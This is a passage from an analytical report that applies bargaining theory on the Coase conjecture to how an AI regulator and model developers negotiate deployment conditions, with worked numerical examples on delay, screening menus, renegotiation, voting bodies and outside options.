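With two types of developer, a deadline can stop the regulator's demand from falling at all. In the example with values of 10 and 4, with continuous offers and a decay rate of 100%, the formula in Dilmé (2024) implies that the regulator demands 10 throughout if the deadline is less than about 12 and a half months away. Some capable developers accept at once, others accept gradually, and the rest accept on the last day, while the weaker developers never deploy. With a three-month deadline, the regulator expects to get 6.46 of the 7 it could get by committing. If the deadline is more than about 12 and a half months away, the regulator demands 4 almost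 immediately.

Frequent review alone is therefore not enough to destroy the regulator's leverage. Güth and Ritzberger (1998), in *On durable goods monopolies and the Coase-Conjecture*, reach the same conclusion for the uniform case, where the full collapse occurs only if the delay between offers is negligible and the horizon is infinite.

A final demand has force only if deployment is still worth a lot on the last day. Obsolescence therefore makes a poor deadline. Nobody will bargain over a model after its successor arrives, but a model about to be replaced is already worth very little. A large contract open only to models approved by a certain date would come closer to what the theory requires.

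A legal deadline gives the regulator leverage only if it would turn developers away once the deadline passed, including those willing to accept a strictness of 4. If the law grants approval automatically when time runs out, the deadline helps the developer. With three months to go and a decay rate of 100%, no developer would then accept conditions that reduce its model's value by more than 22%, because waiting would reduce it by only that much.

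## What changes when the hidden fact is the danger itself?

In the examples so far, values were private, so the regulator gained equally from approving any developer on given terms. With interdependent values, its gain also depends on which model it approves. The regulator then gives something up when it makes a milder offer, and it also changes how much danger it lets through.

For this case it is easier to measure offers by leniency, starting from the strictest conditions that any developer would accept. The new example again has two types:

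| | Eager developer | Reluctant developer |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of its model | Higher | Lower |
| Leniency it needs before it will accept | 0 | 10 |
| Worth of approval to the regulator, before leniency | 6 | 12 |
| Share of developers | 70% | 30% |

The eager developer has a very capable model that would earn a lot, so the developer would deploy it even under the strictest conditions. The same capability makes the model dangerous, so its approval is worth only 6 to the regulator after subtracting the expected harm. The reluctant developer's model is safer but earns little, and strict conditions would wipe out the profit. If the regulator grants leniency *L*, it gets the worth of the approval minus *L*, and the developer gets *L* minus the leniency it needs to deploy. The combined gain from approval is 6 with the eager developer and 2 with the reluctant one.

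### When can a regulator approve everyone at once?

If every developer deploys immediately, the regulator cannot treat them differently, because an eager developer can always claim to be reluctant. It must therefore give every developer the leniency that the most reluctant type needs. The regulator avoids a loss only if approval is worth at least that much on average.

In the example, the average worth is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 12 = 7.8, and the reluctant developer needs 10, so the regulator would lose 2.2 per developer by approving everyone at once. Ausubel and colleagues attribute the general condition to work by Samuelson and Myerson in the 1980s. It applies to every voluntary bargaining scheme, including those with full commitment. With private values, the condition holds automatically whenever each agreement is worth making, so it has not come up before.

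When there are many types of developer, the regulator can fail to reach agreement with any of them. Suppose developers' needs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each approval is worth one and a half times what that developer needs, so every approval is worthwhile. An offer of leniency *L* attracts all the developers that need less than *L*. They need *L*/2 on average, so their approvals are worth an average of only 0.75*L*. The regulator therefore loses on any offer it makes, and no scheme leads to any agreement. This is George Akerlof's argument about used cars, in which the bad cars drive the good ones off the market.

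Deneckere and Liang (2006) show in *Bargaining with Interdependent Values* that delay in the repeated-offer game disappears as offers become more frequent, as Coase predicted, if the average worth covers the most reluctant type's need and some regularity conditions hold. If the shares in the example are reversed, so that 30% of developers are eager and 70% reluctant, the average worth becomes 10.2. However short the review interval, the regulator then makes at most four offers, the last of them 10. As the interval shrinks to zero, it approves everyone at once at 10 and gets 0.2 per developer. With a single final offer, it would grant no leniency, settle only with the eager developers and get 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 per developer.

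### Why the wait survives frequent offers

When 70% of developers are eager, the condition fails and the outcome changes. Economists had seen signs of this before Deneckere and Liang. Vincent (1989) found in *Bargaining With Common Values* that long delays are typical when values are linked, and gave an example in which the parties rationally break off talks although both know an agreement would benefit them.

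The backward calculation from the private-values case shows where the delay comes from. Suppose there are 100 developers, 70 eager and 30 reluctant. After some rounds, all 30 reluctant developers and *x* eager ones remain. If the regulator now offers 10, everyone accepts. The regulator gains 2 from each reluctant developer and loses 4 on each eager one, for a net gain of 60 − 4*x*.

The regulator could instead hold out for one more round. The eager developers know they will get 10 next round, so they will accept 10δ now. The regulator gets (6 − 10δ)*x* from them today and 60 from the reluctant developers one round later. Holding out is better by 10(1 − δ)*x* − 60(1 − δ), which is positive if *x* is more than 6. As before, this threshold does not depend on the review interval.

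Each earlier offer is smaller, because an eager developer that accepts it avoids a longer wait. The offer made *n* rounds before the last is 10δⁿ. Ausubel and colleagues give a formula for how many eager developers accept each offer. Apart from the opening offer, which attracts a larger group, it amounts to a simple rule:

number accepting an offer = number accepting the next offer × 6 / (size of the next offer).

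With private values, these groups always grew as the calculation moved back in time, so a fixed number of rounds covered everyone. Here the next offer is at first well above 6, so the groups shrink. With very frequent reviews, they contain about 6, 3.6, 2.2 and 1.3 developers, and so on. Together they include only 15 developers, however many rounds we count. The other 55 eager developers have to settle earlier, on terms low enough for the groups to grow again.

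Once the offers fall below 6, the rule reverses and the groups grow back in the same proportions in which they shrank, which takes just as many rounds. Moving from 10 down to 6 requires a wait that leaves 60% of a payoff's value. The second stretch leaves 60% of that, or 36%, and lowers the offer to 3.6. If value decays at a rate of 1 a year, the whole wait is ln(1/0.36) ≈ 1.02 years. This doubling of the wait is Deneckere and Liang's "double delay".

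In the limit, therefore, 55% of developers, all of them eager, settle at once at 3.6. Almost nobody else settles during the next year or so, and then the remaining 45% receive 10. An eager developer is indifferent between settling at once and waiting, since 10 after the wait is worth 3.6 today. The regulator's average payoff is 0.55 × (6 − 3.6) = 1.32, all of it from the developers who settle at once.

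*Bargaining over a Divisible Good in the Market for Lemons* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2017) explains the wait by the proposer's expected gain. The first burst leaves 15 eager and 30 reluctant developers. Their approvals are worth exactly 10 on average, so the regulator breaks even by offering 10. If it expected a profit, it would want to hurry, and the usual argument for giving way would apply. If it expected a loss, it would not offer 10 at all. Because it breaks even, it has nothing to lose by waiting, so it keeps making slightly milder offers, which developers accept with a probability close to zero.

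The next table applies the two-type formulas at different review intervals, again with value decaying at a rate of 1 a year.

| Review interval | Offers | Opening leniency | Longest wait | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4 | 0.50 | 3 years | 3.20 |
| 90 days | 7 | 2.28 | 540 days | 1.92 |
| 30 days | 15 | 3.16 | 420 days | 1.23 |
| 7 days | 56 | 3.48 | 385 days | 1.27 |
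| Limit of continuous offers | – | 3.60 | 373 days | 1.32 |
| Single final offer | 1 | 0 | Reluctant developer never deploys | 4.20 |

The regulator still loses most of its leverage as review cycles shorten. But the loss stops growing once reviews are about monthly, and the regulator keeps nearly a third of the 4.2 it could get by committing to a single offer. Under weekly review, about half of all developers settle in the first five weeks. Later, fewer than two in 100 settle over a stretch of 38 weeks. Deneckere and Liang find that with more than two types, agreement comes in several bursts, separated by long periods in which it is very unlikely.

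Only developers with dangerous models deploy in the first burst, which is a strange result for a safety regulator. Those with safe models wait a year. The regulator learns this from the first burst, but again only once the terms are final. All the developers who wait get the mildest terms, although a third of them also have dangerous models.

Frequent offers are also wasteful. If everyone deployed at once, the combined payoff to the regulator and the developer would average 4.8. A single final offer produces 4.2, because the reluctant developers stay out, and frequent offers produce only 3.84. Deneckere and Liang note that frequent offers can do worse than a one-period game. Ausubel and colleagues point out that the delay is longer than developers' incentives require, because the last eager developers could settle at 3.6 on day one with the rest. In the example, a regulator that could commit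 would need to make the reluctant developers wait only about five months to break even, which would raise the combined payoff to about 4.59.

All this assumes that the regulator approves an AI model entirely or not at all. *Bargaining over a Divisible Good in the Market for Lemons* (Gerardi, Maestri and Monzón, 2022) shows that the proposer's remaining payoff falls to zero if the parties can trade in small pieces and the first pieces are the most valuable. Approving an AI model for a few users at a time might have that effect, although in the paper's bargaining game the proposer learns nothing from the pieces it already has.

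### Greater danger makes refusal more credible

The regulator can hold out for a year because it would take a loss by giving everyone 10 today. That loss is larger if the eager developers' models are more dangerous. The table varies the value of approving an eager developer and keeps everything else the same, with offers arbitrarily frequent.

| Worth of approving an eager developer | Share settling at once | Leniency they get | Wait for the rest | Regulator's payoff | Payoff from a single final offer |
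|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (private values) | 100% | 10 | None | 2.00 | 8.40 |
| 9 | 10% | 8.10 | 77 days | 0.09 | 6.30 |
| 6 | 55% | 3.60 | 373 days | 1.32 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 61% | 0.90 | 2.4 years | 1.29 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.10 | 4.6 years | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The regulator keeps about 1% of what a single final offer would bring when the worth is 9, and 81% when it is 1. The danger partly substitutes for commitment, because eager developers can see that the regulator will not want to soften its terms soon. This hurts safe developers, who have to wait. At a decay rate of 1 a year, a model loses 91% of its value over a 2.4-year wait, so the delay is almost as bad for them as a ban.

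The length of the wait also depends on how fast models lose value. In the original example, the wait is six months at a decay rate of 200%, about a year at 100% and ten years at 10%. Developers settle once a certain share of the value is gone, which takes longer if value falls slowly.

Evans (1989), in *Sequential Bargaining with Correlated Values*, studied the extreme case in which an agreement with the eager type is worth nothing to the proposer. He found that talks can reach an impasse if the proposer is too impatient compared with the other side. The proposer then in effect makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

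Approving some AI models might have negative value even under the strictest conditions. Waiting cannot then separate the types. Eager developers accept any offer that a reluctant one would, and smaller ones too, so every offer below 10 attracts only models that the regulator wants to keep off the market. The regulator can either approve everyone at 10 or approve nobody. If the average value of approval is below 10, it rejects everyone, including the safe developers, unless it has another way to tell them apart.

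### When the dangerous developers hold out

So far, this report has assumed that the dangerous developer is the one eager to deploy. This is plausible if capability drives both profit and harm. But danger could also make a developer reluctant to accept conditions. An outside safety test is a small burden if the model passes, but may prevent a launch if it fails. The same is true of transparency in Fryer's proposal. A developer that keeps refusing such a condition may be doing so because it knows its model is dangerous.

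In a one-off trade, this reversed link helps. *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* (2026) models a buyer and a seller who each have some information about an asset and want opposite things from it, so each side's willingness to trade is good news for the other. At a fixed price halfway between the extremes, they trade 44% of the time, compared with an ideal 50%, and get 89% of the possible gain.

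There seems to be no published solution for the repeated-offer game with this link, so the results below are derived using the same methods as before. Suppose the eager developer is now the safe one and its approval is worth 12. The reluctant developer still needs 10, but its model is dangerous and its approval is worth only 6. The shares are again 70% and 30%.

A refusal still suggests that the developer needs more leniency, but it now also suggests that the model is dangerous, which makes approval worth less to the regulator. In the earlier example, a refusal suggested that the model was safer, and it eventually persuaded the regulator to offer 10. Here, the more often a developer refuses, the less the regulator wants to approve its model on mild terms.

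The regulator never offers everyone 10, although it would gain slightly by doing so before any refusal, when approval is worth 10.2 on average. Suppose developers expected an offer of 10 next month. At a decay rate of 1 a year, a safe developer would accept 9.3 today and a dangerous one would refuse. The regulator would do better by offering 9.3 today than by offering 10 at any time, because it would concede less and avoid approving the dangerous model, so developers cannot expect an offer of 10.

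The highest offer developers expect must then be below 10, and only safe developers would accept it. They would accept slightly less one review earlier, so the regulator never needs to make that offer. This argument rules out every offer above zero. The regulator therefore offers no leniency, safe developers accept immediately, and dangerous ones never deploy. The regulator's payoff is 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 under yearly or daily review, which is the most it could get with commitment.

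With many types of developer, the regulator softens its conditions further and then stops. Suppose developers' needs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each approval is worth 12 minus the developer's need, so the most reluctant developers have the most dangerous models. Approving a developer that needs 6 is worth exactly 6 to the regulator. To approve a developer that needs more than 6, the regulator would have to give up more than the approval is worth.

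We can solve this case like the earlier example with evenly spread values. In the stationary equilibrium, the opening offer approaches 6 as reviews become more frequent. The 60% of developers with the safest models settle almost at once, and the other 40% never deploy. The regulator gets 0.6 × (9 − 6) = 1.8 per developer, because the approvals it grants are worth 9 on average. With commitment it would offer 4 and get 2.4, so without commitment it still gets three quarters as much. If every approval were worth 6, the regulator would stop softening its offer at the same point, but its payoff would be zero.

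The reversed link does not help if even the most dangerous model is worth approving on the terms its developer needs. Suppose approving the safe model is worth 14 to the regulator and approving the dangerous one is worth 11, and their developers need at least 0 and 10 respectively. After any number of refusals, the regulator still gains at least 1 by offering 10. Because developers know this, the Coase result returns. In the limit, as review cycles shorten, every developer gets 10 at once and the regulator obtains 3.1, compared with 9.8 if it could commit to its terms.

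A regulator's leverage under frequent review therefore depends heavily on whether it actually prefers to leave the last holdouts unapproved. If it does, and the holdouts are the dangerous developers, their refusal also identifies dangerous models before deployment, while the regulator can still act on the information.

The regulator has some influence over whether developers of more dangerous models find a condition easier or harder to bear, because that depends on the condition. A flat fee or a fixed reporting duty is easiest to bear for the developer with the most profitable model, which may be the most dangerous. An outside test for a specific hazard is hardest for the developer whose model has that hazard, so conditions of this kind probably make refusal more informative, even before the regulator combines several conditions in a menu.

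### When the developer is unsure too

Developers do not know exactly how dangerous their models are, and their tests can miss or exaggerate a hazard. In many cases this does not change the theory. In the model that Ausubel and colleagues describe, the informed side receives a signal, and an agreement's value to each side depends on that signal. That value can be an average over everything the signal leaves uncertain. A developer whose tests suggest an 80% chance of a dangerous capability can therefore be treated as a separate type, with its own need for leniency and its own average value to the regulator.

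Noise in the developers' tests does change the numbers in the example where eager developers are the dangerous ones. Overall, 70% of models are still dangerous, but now 90% of eager developers and 23% of reluctant ones have dangerous models. The needs are still 0 and 10. Approving an eager developer is worth 6.6 on average, and approving a reluctant one is worth 10.6. With very frequent offers, eager developers now settle at 4.36, the wait shortens to about ten months, and the regulator gets 1.45 instead of 1.32.

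If the tests are worse still, the outcome changes abruptly. Once more than a third of the reluctant developers have dangerous models, approving them is worth less than the 10 they need, so the regulator will never offer 10. The eager developers then have nothing to wait for and accept the strictest terms at once, which raises the regulator's payoff from about 1.5 to about 4.8. A very small change in the value of approving the reluctant developers causes this jump, because as long as approving them brings even a tiny gain, the regulator will eventually do it, and the eager developers can wait until then.

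Expected risk can stand in for the type only if harm matters to both sides in proportion to its size. Two models may have the same expected damage, one because it causes frequent small frauds and the other because it has a one-in-a-million chance of helping to start a pandemic. A regulator that gives extra weight to catastrophes will not value the two approvals equally. Nor will a developer whose liability is capped, since it would bear the full cost of the frauds but little of the pandemic's. In such cases the regulator needs to know the average value of approval given the developer's signal, and average risk is a poor substitute.

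Developers may also differ in more than risk. A cash-rich company and a struggling startup with equally dangerous models may need different amounts of leniency. The regulator can still group developers by how much leniency they need, since that is all their answers reveal, and estimate the average value of approval within each group. But this average may rise between some groups and fall between others, in which case the two-type results give little guidance. This grouping also assumes that developers learn nothing new while they wait, which is unrealistic if testing continues during the talks.

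It fails in a different way if the regulator has private information. Suppose a government institute has tested the model without telling the developer what it found. A mild offer might then mean that the test went well, so the developer has to consider what the offer reveals as well as whether to accept it. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) describes a similar problem in markets where both sides know something about quality. A buyer's acceptance leads the seller to raise its estimate of the item, so an offer that looked profitable when the seller made it may turn out to be a mistake.

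Even private information about beliefs is enough to cause delay. *Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining* (Feinberg and Skrzypacz, 2005) studies a seller that makes all the offers and has private information about its own estimate of the buyer's valuation. Values are private in the model, so the Coase argument would apply without this extra uncertainty, but with it delay can persist however frequent the offers are. If the buyer thinks the seller might already know the buyer's valuation, delay must occur in a class of equilibria. A developer is in that buyer's position if it suspects the regulator already knows how much its model is worth.

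## Do richer conditions or a different order of offers preserve screening?

So far, the regulator has chosen only how strict its conditions are, but real conditions also differ in kind. An outside audit costs about the same whether a model has a thousand customers or ten million, while a cap on customers costs a developer most when demand for its model is greatest. Monitoring is cheap for a company that already logs everything, and how much monitoring benefits the public depends on what the model can do. Because developers weigh these conditions differently, a regulator can screen developers by offering a menu of packages of conditions instead of softening its demands over time.

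### Packages with two parts

Suppose a package sets how many customers a developer may serve and how much it must spend on oversight, such as audits and monitoring. Half of developers are capable and gain 6 from each million customers, while the weaker half gain 4. Oversight is worth as much to the regulator as it costs the developer. Serving *q* million customers causes harm of *q*²/2, whichever developer serves them.

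The combined gain is largest when access grows until the harm from extra customers equals what the developer earns from them. This happens at 6 million customers for the capable developer and 4 million for the weaker one. A regulator that knew the developer's type would allow this much access and demand oversight worth the developer's entire gain, which is 36 or 16. If it doesn't know the type, the capable developer can take the weaker one's package and keep 6 × 4 − 16 = 8.

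The regulator can reduce this temptation by making the weaker developer's package less attractive. Its best menu offers 2 million customers with oversight of 8, or 6 million with oversight of 32. The capable developer gains 4 from either package and takes the larger one. The weaker developer would lose from the larger package, so it takes the smaller one.

| Situation | Weaker developer: customers, oversight | Capable developer: customers, oversight | Regulator's average payoff |
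|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows the type | 4 million, 16 | 6 million, 36 | 13 |
| Menu, accepted terms final | 2 million, 8 | 6 million, 32 | 10 |
| Menu, accepted terms open to change | 4 million, 16 | 6 million, 28 | 9 |
| Same package for everyone | 4 million, 16 | 4 million, 16 | 8 |

A regulator can get the 10 even if it cannot commit to future menus, as long as an accepted package is final. According to *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Mechanisms* (Pęski, 2019), G. H. Wang proved this for two types in 1998. Every developer accepts a package from the opening menu, so no one is left to whom the regulator would want to offer softer terms.

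### When accepted terms can change

The weaker developer's package in that menu is wasteful. Once a developer has accepted access to 2 million customers, the regulator knows that the developer is weak. Raising that access to 4 million in return for 8 more in oversight would leave the developer no worse off and the regulator better off by 2. The regulator will therefore want to propose the change. A capable developer can foresee this, so it will take the small package and wait for the upgrade.

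Strulovici (2016), in *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture*, models this problem. In each round, the side without private information offers a menu, and the other side picks a package or keeps the current terms. With probability η, the talks then end and the current terms take effect. Otherwise another round follows, and the terms can change again if both sides agree. If η is 1, the first menu is the only one, which amounts to full commitment. An η close to zero means the parties can meet again almost immediately.

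As η approaches zero, every equilibrium leads to the same outcome, shown for the example in the third row of the table. Each developer gets the access that suits it, so the outcome is efficient and fully separating. The regulator learns the developer's type and can use it, because the capable developer accepts a package that would be too burdensome for the weaker one. But the capable developer keeps an information rent of 8 instead of 4. The packages also don't depend on the share of capable developers, whereas the best menu under commitment does.

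The regulator's position is weak because it can always end the talks by offering each type its efficient package, which both will accept. If it holds out for more, it risks having the talks end on wasteful terms. Strulovici shows that the regulator still never completely stops trying to screen. In the example, cutting the weaker developer's access by a small amount *x* below 4 million wastes *x*²/2 but reduces the capable developer's rent by 2*x*. For *x* = 0.1, the waste is 0.005 and the saving is 0.2. Some small cut is therefore worthwhile however few capable developers remain, but the cuts shrink toward zero as the rounds become more frequent.

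Most of this happens in the opening menu, which is already nearly efficient, so outsiders would see few later changes. Strulovici warns against concluding from this that renegotiation is difficult. An AI regulator whose agreements rarely change may still have set lenient terms because both sides knew the terms could be renegotiated.

The original Coase result is a special case in which the efficient outcome is the same for every type. A buyer of land either gets the land or doesn't. If no developer in the example could serve more than 4 million customers, both types would get 4 million customers and oversight of 16, and the regulator would get 8. It gets 9 only because the efficient amount of access differs between the two types.

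Existing terms can also help the regulator. Suppose every developer already serves 5 million customers, which is too many for the weaker developer and too few for the capable one. The regulator can offer to reduce oversight by 4 if a developer gives up a million customers, or to allow a million more customers if it accepts 6 more oversight. The weaker developer is willing to take the first trade and would lose 2 from the second, while the reverse holds for the capable developer. Either trade gains the regulator 0.5. Strulovici proves that, from starting points like this one, the regulator learns the developer's type at once and keeps the entire gain from the change, however often it can make offers.

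The theorem covers only two types. Gretschko and Wambach (2018), in *Contract Design with Limited Commitment*, find that with a continuous range of types, groups of them can go on sharing a package even though both sides can renegotiate without cost. To see why in the example, suppose developers' gains per million customers range continuously from 4 to 6, and all of them serve 4 million customers with oversight of 16. The regulator gets 8 from each. To give every developer the access that suits it, the regulator must leave each one enough profit to stop it from imitating the developer just below. These rents add up to 10 for the most capable developer, out of a total gain of 18, so the regulator would still get 8 and has no reason to change the packages. With only two types, the rent is 8 and the regulator gets 10 from the capable developer. If a third type is added halfway between them,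 the regulator gets 9.

In their solution, the uninformed side offers many packages, each shared by a group of types, and only the lowest type in each group gets the package that is efficient for it. For AI regulation, this would mean tiers of access. The regulator would learn which tier a developer belongs to, but not where it stands within the tier.

### When the eager developer also does more harm

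So far, we have assumed that serving a given number of customers causes the same harm whichever developer does it. If the harm depends on the developer's type, renegotiation may fail to separate the developers even when there are only two.

*Contract (Re-)Negotiation with Private and Common Values* (Gretschko and Wambach, 2017) distinguishes two classes of such cases, each named after a well-known model. In Spence's model of education, the worker who finds studying easier also becomes more productive by studying, so the two sides rank the types the same way. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model of insurance, the customer who values extra cover most is also the one whose cover costs the insurer most, so the rankings conflict. Only efficient and fully separating terms survive renegotiation in the Spence class, while inefficient and partly pooled terms can also survive in the Rothschild–Stiglitz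 class.

They give the example of a public authority buying from a firm that may use a cheap, dirty technology or a costlier, cleaner one. An AI developer that saves money on safeguards resembles the dirty firm, since it earns more from each customer and does more harm. A developer whose safeguards make its product more reliable, and therefore more valuable to customers, would belong to the Spence class.

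For example, suppose the developer that earns 6 per million customers is careless, earning that much by neglecting safeguards, and the other developer is careful. The careless developer now causes harm of 4*q* + *q*²/6, which is 13.5 at 3 million customers and 30 at 6 million. The careful developer still causes *q*²/2. The efficient numbers of customers remain 6 million and 4 million. The regulator still gains 8 from the careful developer's efficient package, but it loses 2 on the careless developer's, because oversight of 28 is less than the harm of 30.

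Suppose both types share a package of 3 million customers with oversight of 12, and half the developers on it are careless. The regulator gains 7.5 from each careful developer and loses 1.5 on each careless one, for an average of 3. If it moved both types to their efficient packages, it would average (8 − 2)/2, which is also 3, so it has no reason to reopen the shared package. When the harm was the same for both types, the same move would have raised its average from 7.5 to 9.

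The outcome depends on whether the regulator would rather leave the careless developer unapproved than give it its efficient package. In the example it would, because it loses 2 on that package. Gretschko and Wambach construct an equilibrium for such cases in which the careful developer gets inefficient terms, here too few customers. Some careless developers take those terms too, while others accept the larger, efficient package designed for them. The regulator can identify developers on the larger package as careless, but it can't tell which developers on the smaller one are. If the harm at 6 million customers were below 28, the regulator would gain from both efficient packages, and its offers would still fully separate the two types.

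The same link between eagerness and danger made careful developers wait about a year under all-or-nothing approval. If the regulator offers packages instead, a careful developer can deploy at once, but to fewer customers than would be efficient. The regulator still has some screening power but loses part of the benefit of the careful developer's model.

### More elaborate procedures

Menus help because each type values the differences between packages differently. A more sophisticated procedure for a plain yes-or-no approval does not have this advantage. Skreta (2006), in *Sequentially Optimal Mechanisms*, studied a seller with one object and a finite number of periods in which to sell it. The seller can use any selling procedure in each period but cannot commit to what it will do later if the object remains unsold. Skreta proved that posting a price in each period is optimal for the seller.

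According to Doval and Skreta's *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (2019), a seller earns the same from elaborate mechanisms as from posted prices when there is no last period and the buyer has two possible valuations. The Coase conjecture therefore also applies to a seller who uses elaborate mechanisms. An AI regulator that can only approve or refuse a model would thus gain nothing from questionnaires or lotteries. For example, a lottery that approves half of applicants is a weak threat if the regulator will want to approve the other half next week.

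The developer might also make offers. In Pęski's model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide something with two parts, and only one party's priorities are private. Each can offer a menu or let the other side choose which menu to offer back. When offers are frequent, the uninformed side gets the best screening menu that leaves each type at least as well off as if its type were known. Taking turns therefore still allows screening, provided that accepted deals are final. The result does not extend to three or more parts, where some types may get less than that minimum. If the parties can propose only single packages, several equilibria may exist, including one that is as bad as possible for the informed side.

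### Offering the mild terms first

A regulator normally starts with strict terms and softens them. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) shows that the reverse order can work better if the other side also wants some change. Their example is a legislature that sends bills to a president, who can veto them and keep the existing law.

In an AI version, 0 stands for the current rules and 1 for the strict regime the regulator wants. Each developer has an ideal point between 0 and 1. It might want some regulation because a recognised standard would reassure its customers or one national rule would replace many local ones. Its payoff is its ideal point minus the distance between that point and the agreed policy, so keeping the current rules gives it a payoff of zero.

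Suppose 20% of developers have an ideal point of 0.4 and 80% have one of 0.7. The regulator's payoff equals the agreed policy.

| Policy | Payoff if the ideal point is 0.4 | Payoff if the ideal point is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current rules) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Both types would accept 0.8, so the regulator can get 0.8 by offering it to everyone. Starting at 1 and then lowering the offer to 0.8 doesn't help, because developers with an ideal point of 0.7 prefer 0.8 to 1 and will wait for it if offers come quickly.

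Suppose instead that the regulator opens with an offer just below 0.4. Developers with an ideal point of 0.4 accept, because it is almost exactly what they want. The others refuse, because they expect an offer of 1 next and like it about equally well. The regulator then knows that every remaining developer has an ideal point of 0.7. It can offer 1 and keep offering it, since no developer is left for whom it would need to soften the policy. With very frequent offers, it gets

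0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.88.

More exactly, the regulator gets 0.88δ, because the opening offer has to be 0.4δ and the agreement at 1 comes one review interval later. At a decay rate of 1 a year, this is about 0.863 under weekly review and 0.878 under daily review, so more frequent review now helps the regulator. With full commitment, it could get about 0.907 by offering 1 until a third of the value had gone and then offering 0.8.

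With frequent offers, this strategy beats offering everyone 0.8 only if more than two thirds of developers have the higher ideal point. Above about 81%, the strategy fails because the regulator is too tempted to demand 1 straight away. In the equilibrium that Ali and colleagues construct for that case, the regulator demands 1 first, and some developers accept. It then chooses at random between softening gradually and switching to the low offer.

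The strategy works only if developers want some regulation. If every condition were a burden, as in the earlier examples, every developer would accept the mild opening offer. Here only some developers accept it, because the others want stricter rules. Those holding out must also dislike the current rules enough to accept 1 in the end.

The accepted terms must also be final. A developer that accepts 0.4 reveals that it would have accepted 0.8. If the regulator could later raise the policy to 0.8 without the developer's consent, the developer would have little reason to accept the mild offer. Ali and colleagues assume that neither side reopens an accepted deal, which would be a strong assumption for an AI regulator that regularly revises its conditions.

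Even with final terms, the regulator cannot count on getting almost its full commitment payoff. Ali and colleagues prove that when ideal points span a continuous range, the proposer can get that much in equilibrium under certain conditions. Under similar conditions, there is also a Coasian equilibrium, in which the proposer compromises quickly and most types get roughly their ideal policy.

The difference depends on the distribution of ideal points. Suppose they range from 0 to 1, and developers become steadily more common as they get friendlier to regulation, with the friendliest three times as common as the least friendly. The regulator then gets about 0.583 in the Coasian equilibrium and 0.625 in the better one. If the ideal points are spread evenly, the two payoffs are equal. Ali and colleagues interpret the choice between equilibria as a matter of norms, so developers' expectations about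 how a regulator responds to refusals could matter as much here as its review interval.

### When several people have to agree

A regulator may also need the consent of a group, such as an industry body whose member companies vote on a common standard. Ali and colleagues show that under majority rule, the group can behave exactly like its median member if the members know each other's preferences and the proposer sees only whether each proposal passes. This can change if the proposer also sees how each member voted.

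Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, studies a group whose members each receive a private signal about the same unknown fact. The fact might be whether customers will soon insist on strong safeguards. If they will, every member would accept stricter rules. The proposer and all members see every vote. Members again have ideal points, this time halfway between no regulation and the strictest rules they would accept.

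The decisive member is the one whose vote completes the required number, counting from most to least favourable. Suppose this member would accept strictness up to 7 if demand for safeguards is high and up to 4 if it is low, and the chance of high demand is 70%. The table shows the most the regulator can get in equilibrium when offers are very frequent and the signals are almost perfect.

| Member with much better information | Strictness if demand is high | Strictness if demand is low | Regulator's average payoff |
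|---|---|---|---|
| The decisive member | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| One that would accept up to 10 | 6 | 4 | 5.4 |
| One that would accept up to 11 or more | 7 | 4 | 6.1 |
| None, all signals equally precise | 7 | 4 | 6.1 |

With a single final offer, the regulator would demand 7 and get 4.9 on average. Being able to revise its offer therefore hurts the regulator if the decisive member is the best informed, and helps it in the other cases.

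When at least two votes are needed and all signals are equally precise, the regulator can exploit the members' difficulty in acting together. Two members cast the votes that matter. If both reject the strict proposal, the regulator concludes that demand is low and offers 4. If only one rejects it, the two votes cancel out, so the regulator learns nothing and makes the same proposal again. A member that knows demand is high expects the other to know it too. It votes yes because voting no alone would only delay the strict standard, even though both members might have preferred to reject the proposal together. This argument holds even if the members want no regulation.

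If one member has much better information than the others, the regulator relies on that member's vote alone. The member can bring the proposal down to 4 by voting no, so it accepts a stricter standard only if it likes that standard at least as much as 4. A member that would accept up to 10 has an ideal point of 5. It likes 4 and 6 equally, so the regulator can get at most 6. The decisive member has an ideal point of 3.5 when demand is high and prefers 4 to anything stricter, so the Coase result holds again.

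Requiring more votes can then help the regulator, although it would hurt a regulator limited to one offer. Suppose a higher threshold makes another member decisive, and that member would accept offers up to 6.5 if demand is high and 3.5 if it is low. The well-informed member with an ideal point of 5 now expects 3.5 after a rejection, so it accepts offers up to 6.5. The regulator's average payoff rises from 5.4 to 5.6.

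These payoffs are the highest possible in equilibrium, and Evdokimov notes that many other equilibria exist. The model replaces each member after every vote with an identical one that has a new signal, which simplifies the mathematics but is unlike a real industry body. The result for equally precise signals also requires that members cannot agree in advance to vote no. This may be realistic for competing companies, but much less so for a single developer's board, whose directors can talk before they vote.

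## What if the developer can leave, or deploy while it waits?

So far, a developer that refuses an offer can only wait for the next one, but real developers have other options. A developer may end the talks for good, for example by publishing its model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), which leaves the regulator little to approve. Or it may keep negotiating while it earns money from the model under existing terms. The first option can strengthen the regulator's position, while the second weakens it.

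### The developers with least to gain leave first

A developer's *outside option* is what it gets by ending talks for good. Suppose that in the original example, either type can refuse an offer, leave and get 1. The capable developer, whose model is worth 10, will then accept a strictness of at most 9, and the weaker one at most 3. Board and Pycia (2014), in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, proved that the proposer makes the same demand in every period, the one a proposer with commitment would choose, so frequent review does not push the demand down to 3.

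The regulator never demands less than 3, for the same reason that it never went below 4 when nobody could leave. The weaker developer therefore gets at most 1 by accepting a demand, and it can get 1 by leaving today. Under monthly review, getting 1 next month is worth only 0.92 now, so if the weaker developer refuses a demand, it leaves immediately.

Any developer still negotiating next month must therefore be capable, and the regulator has no reason to demand less than 9 from it. The capable developer would then gain at most 1 by staying, and would get it a month late, so it too accepts today's offer or leaves. With more types, the same reasoning applies to each in turn, starting with those that have the least to gain from approval.

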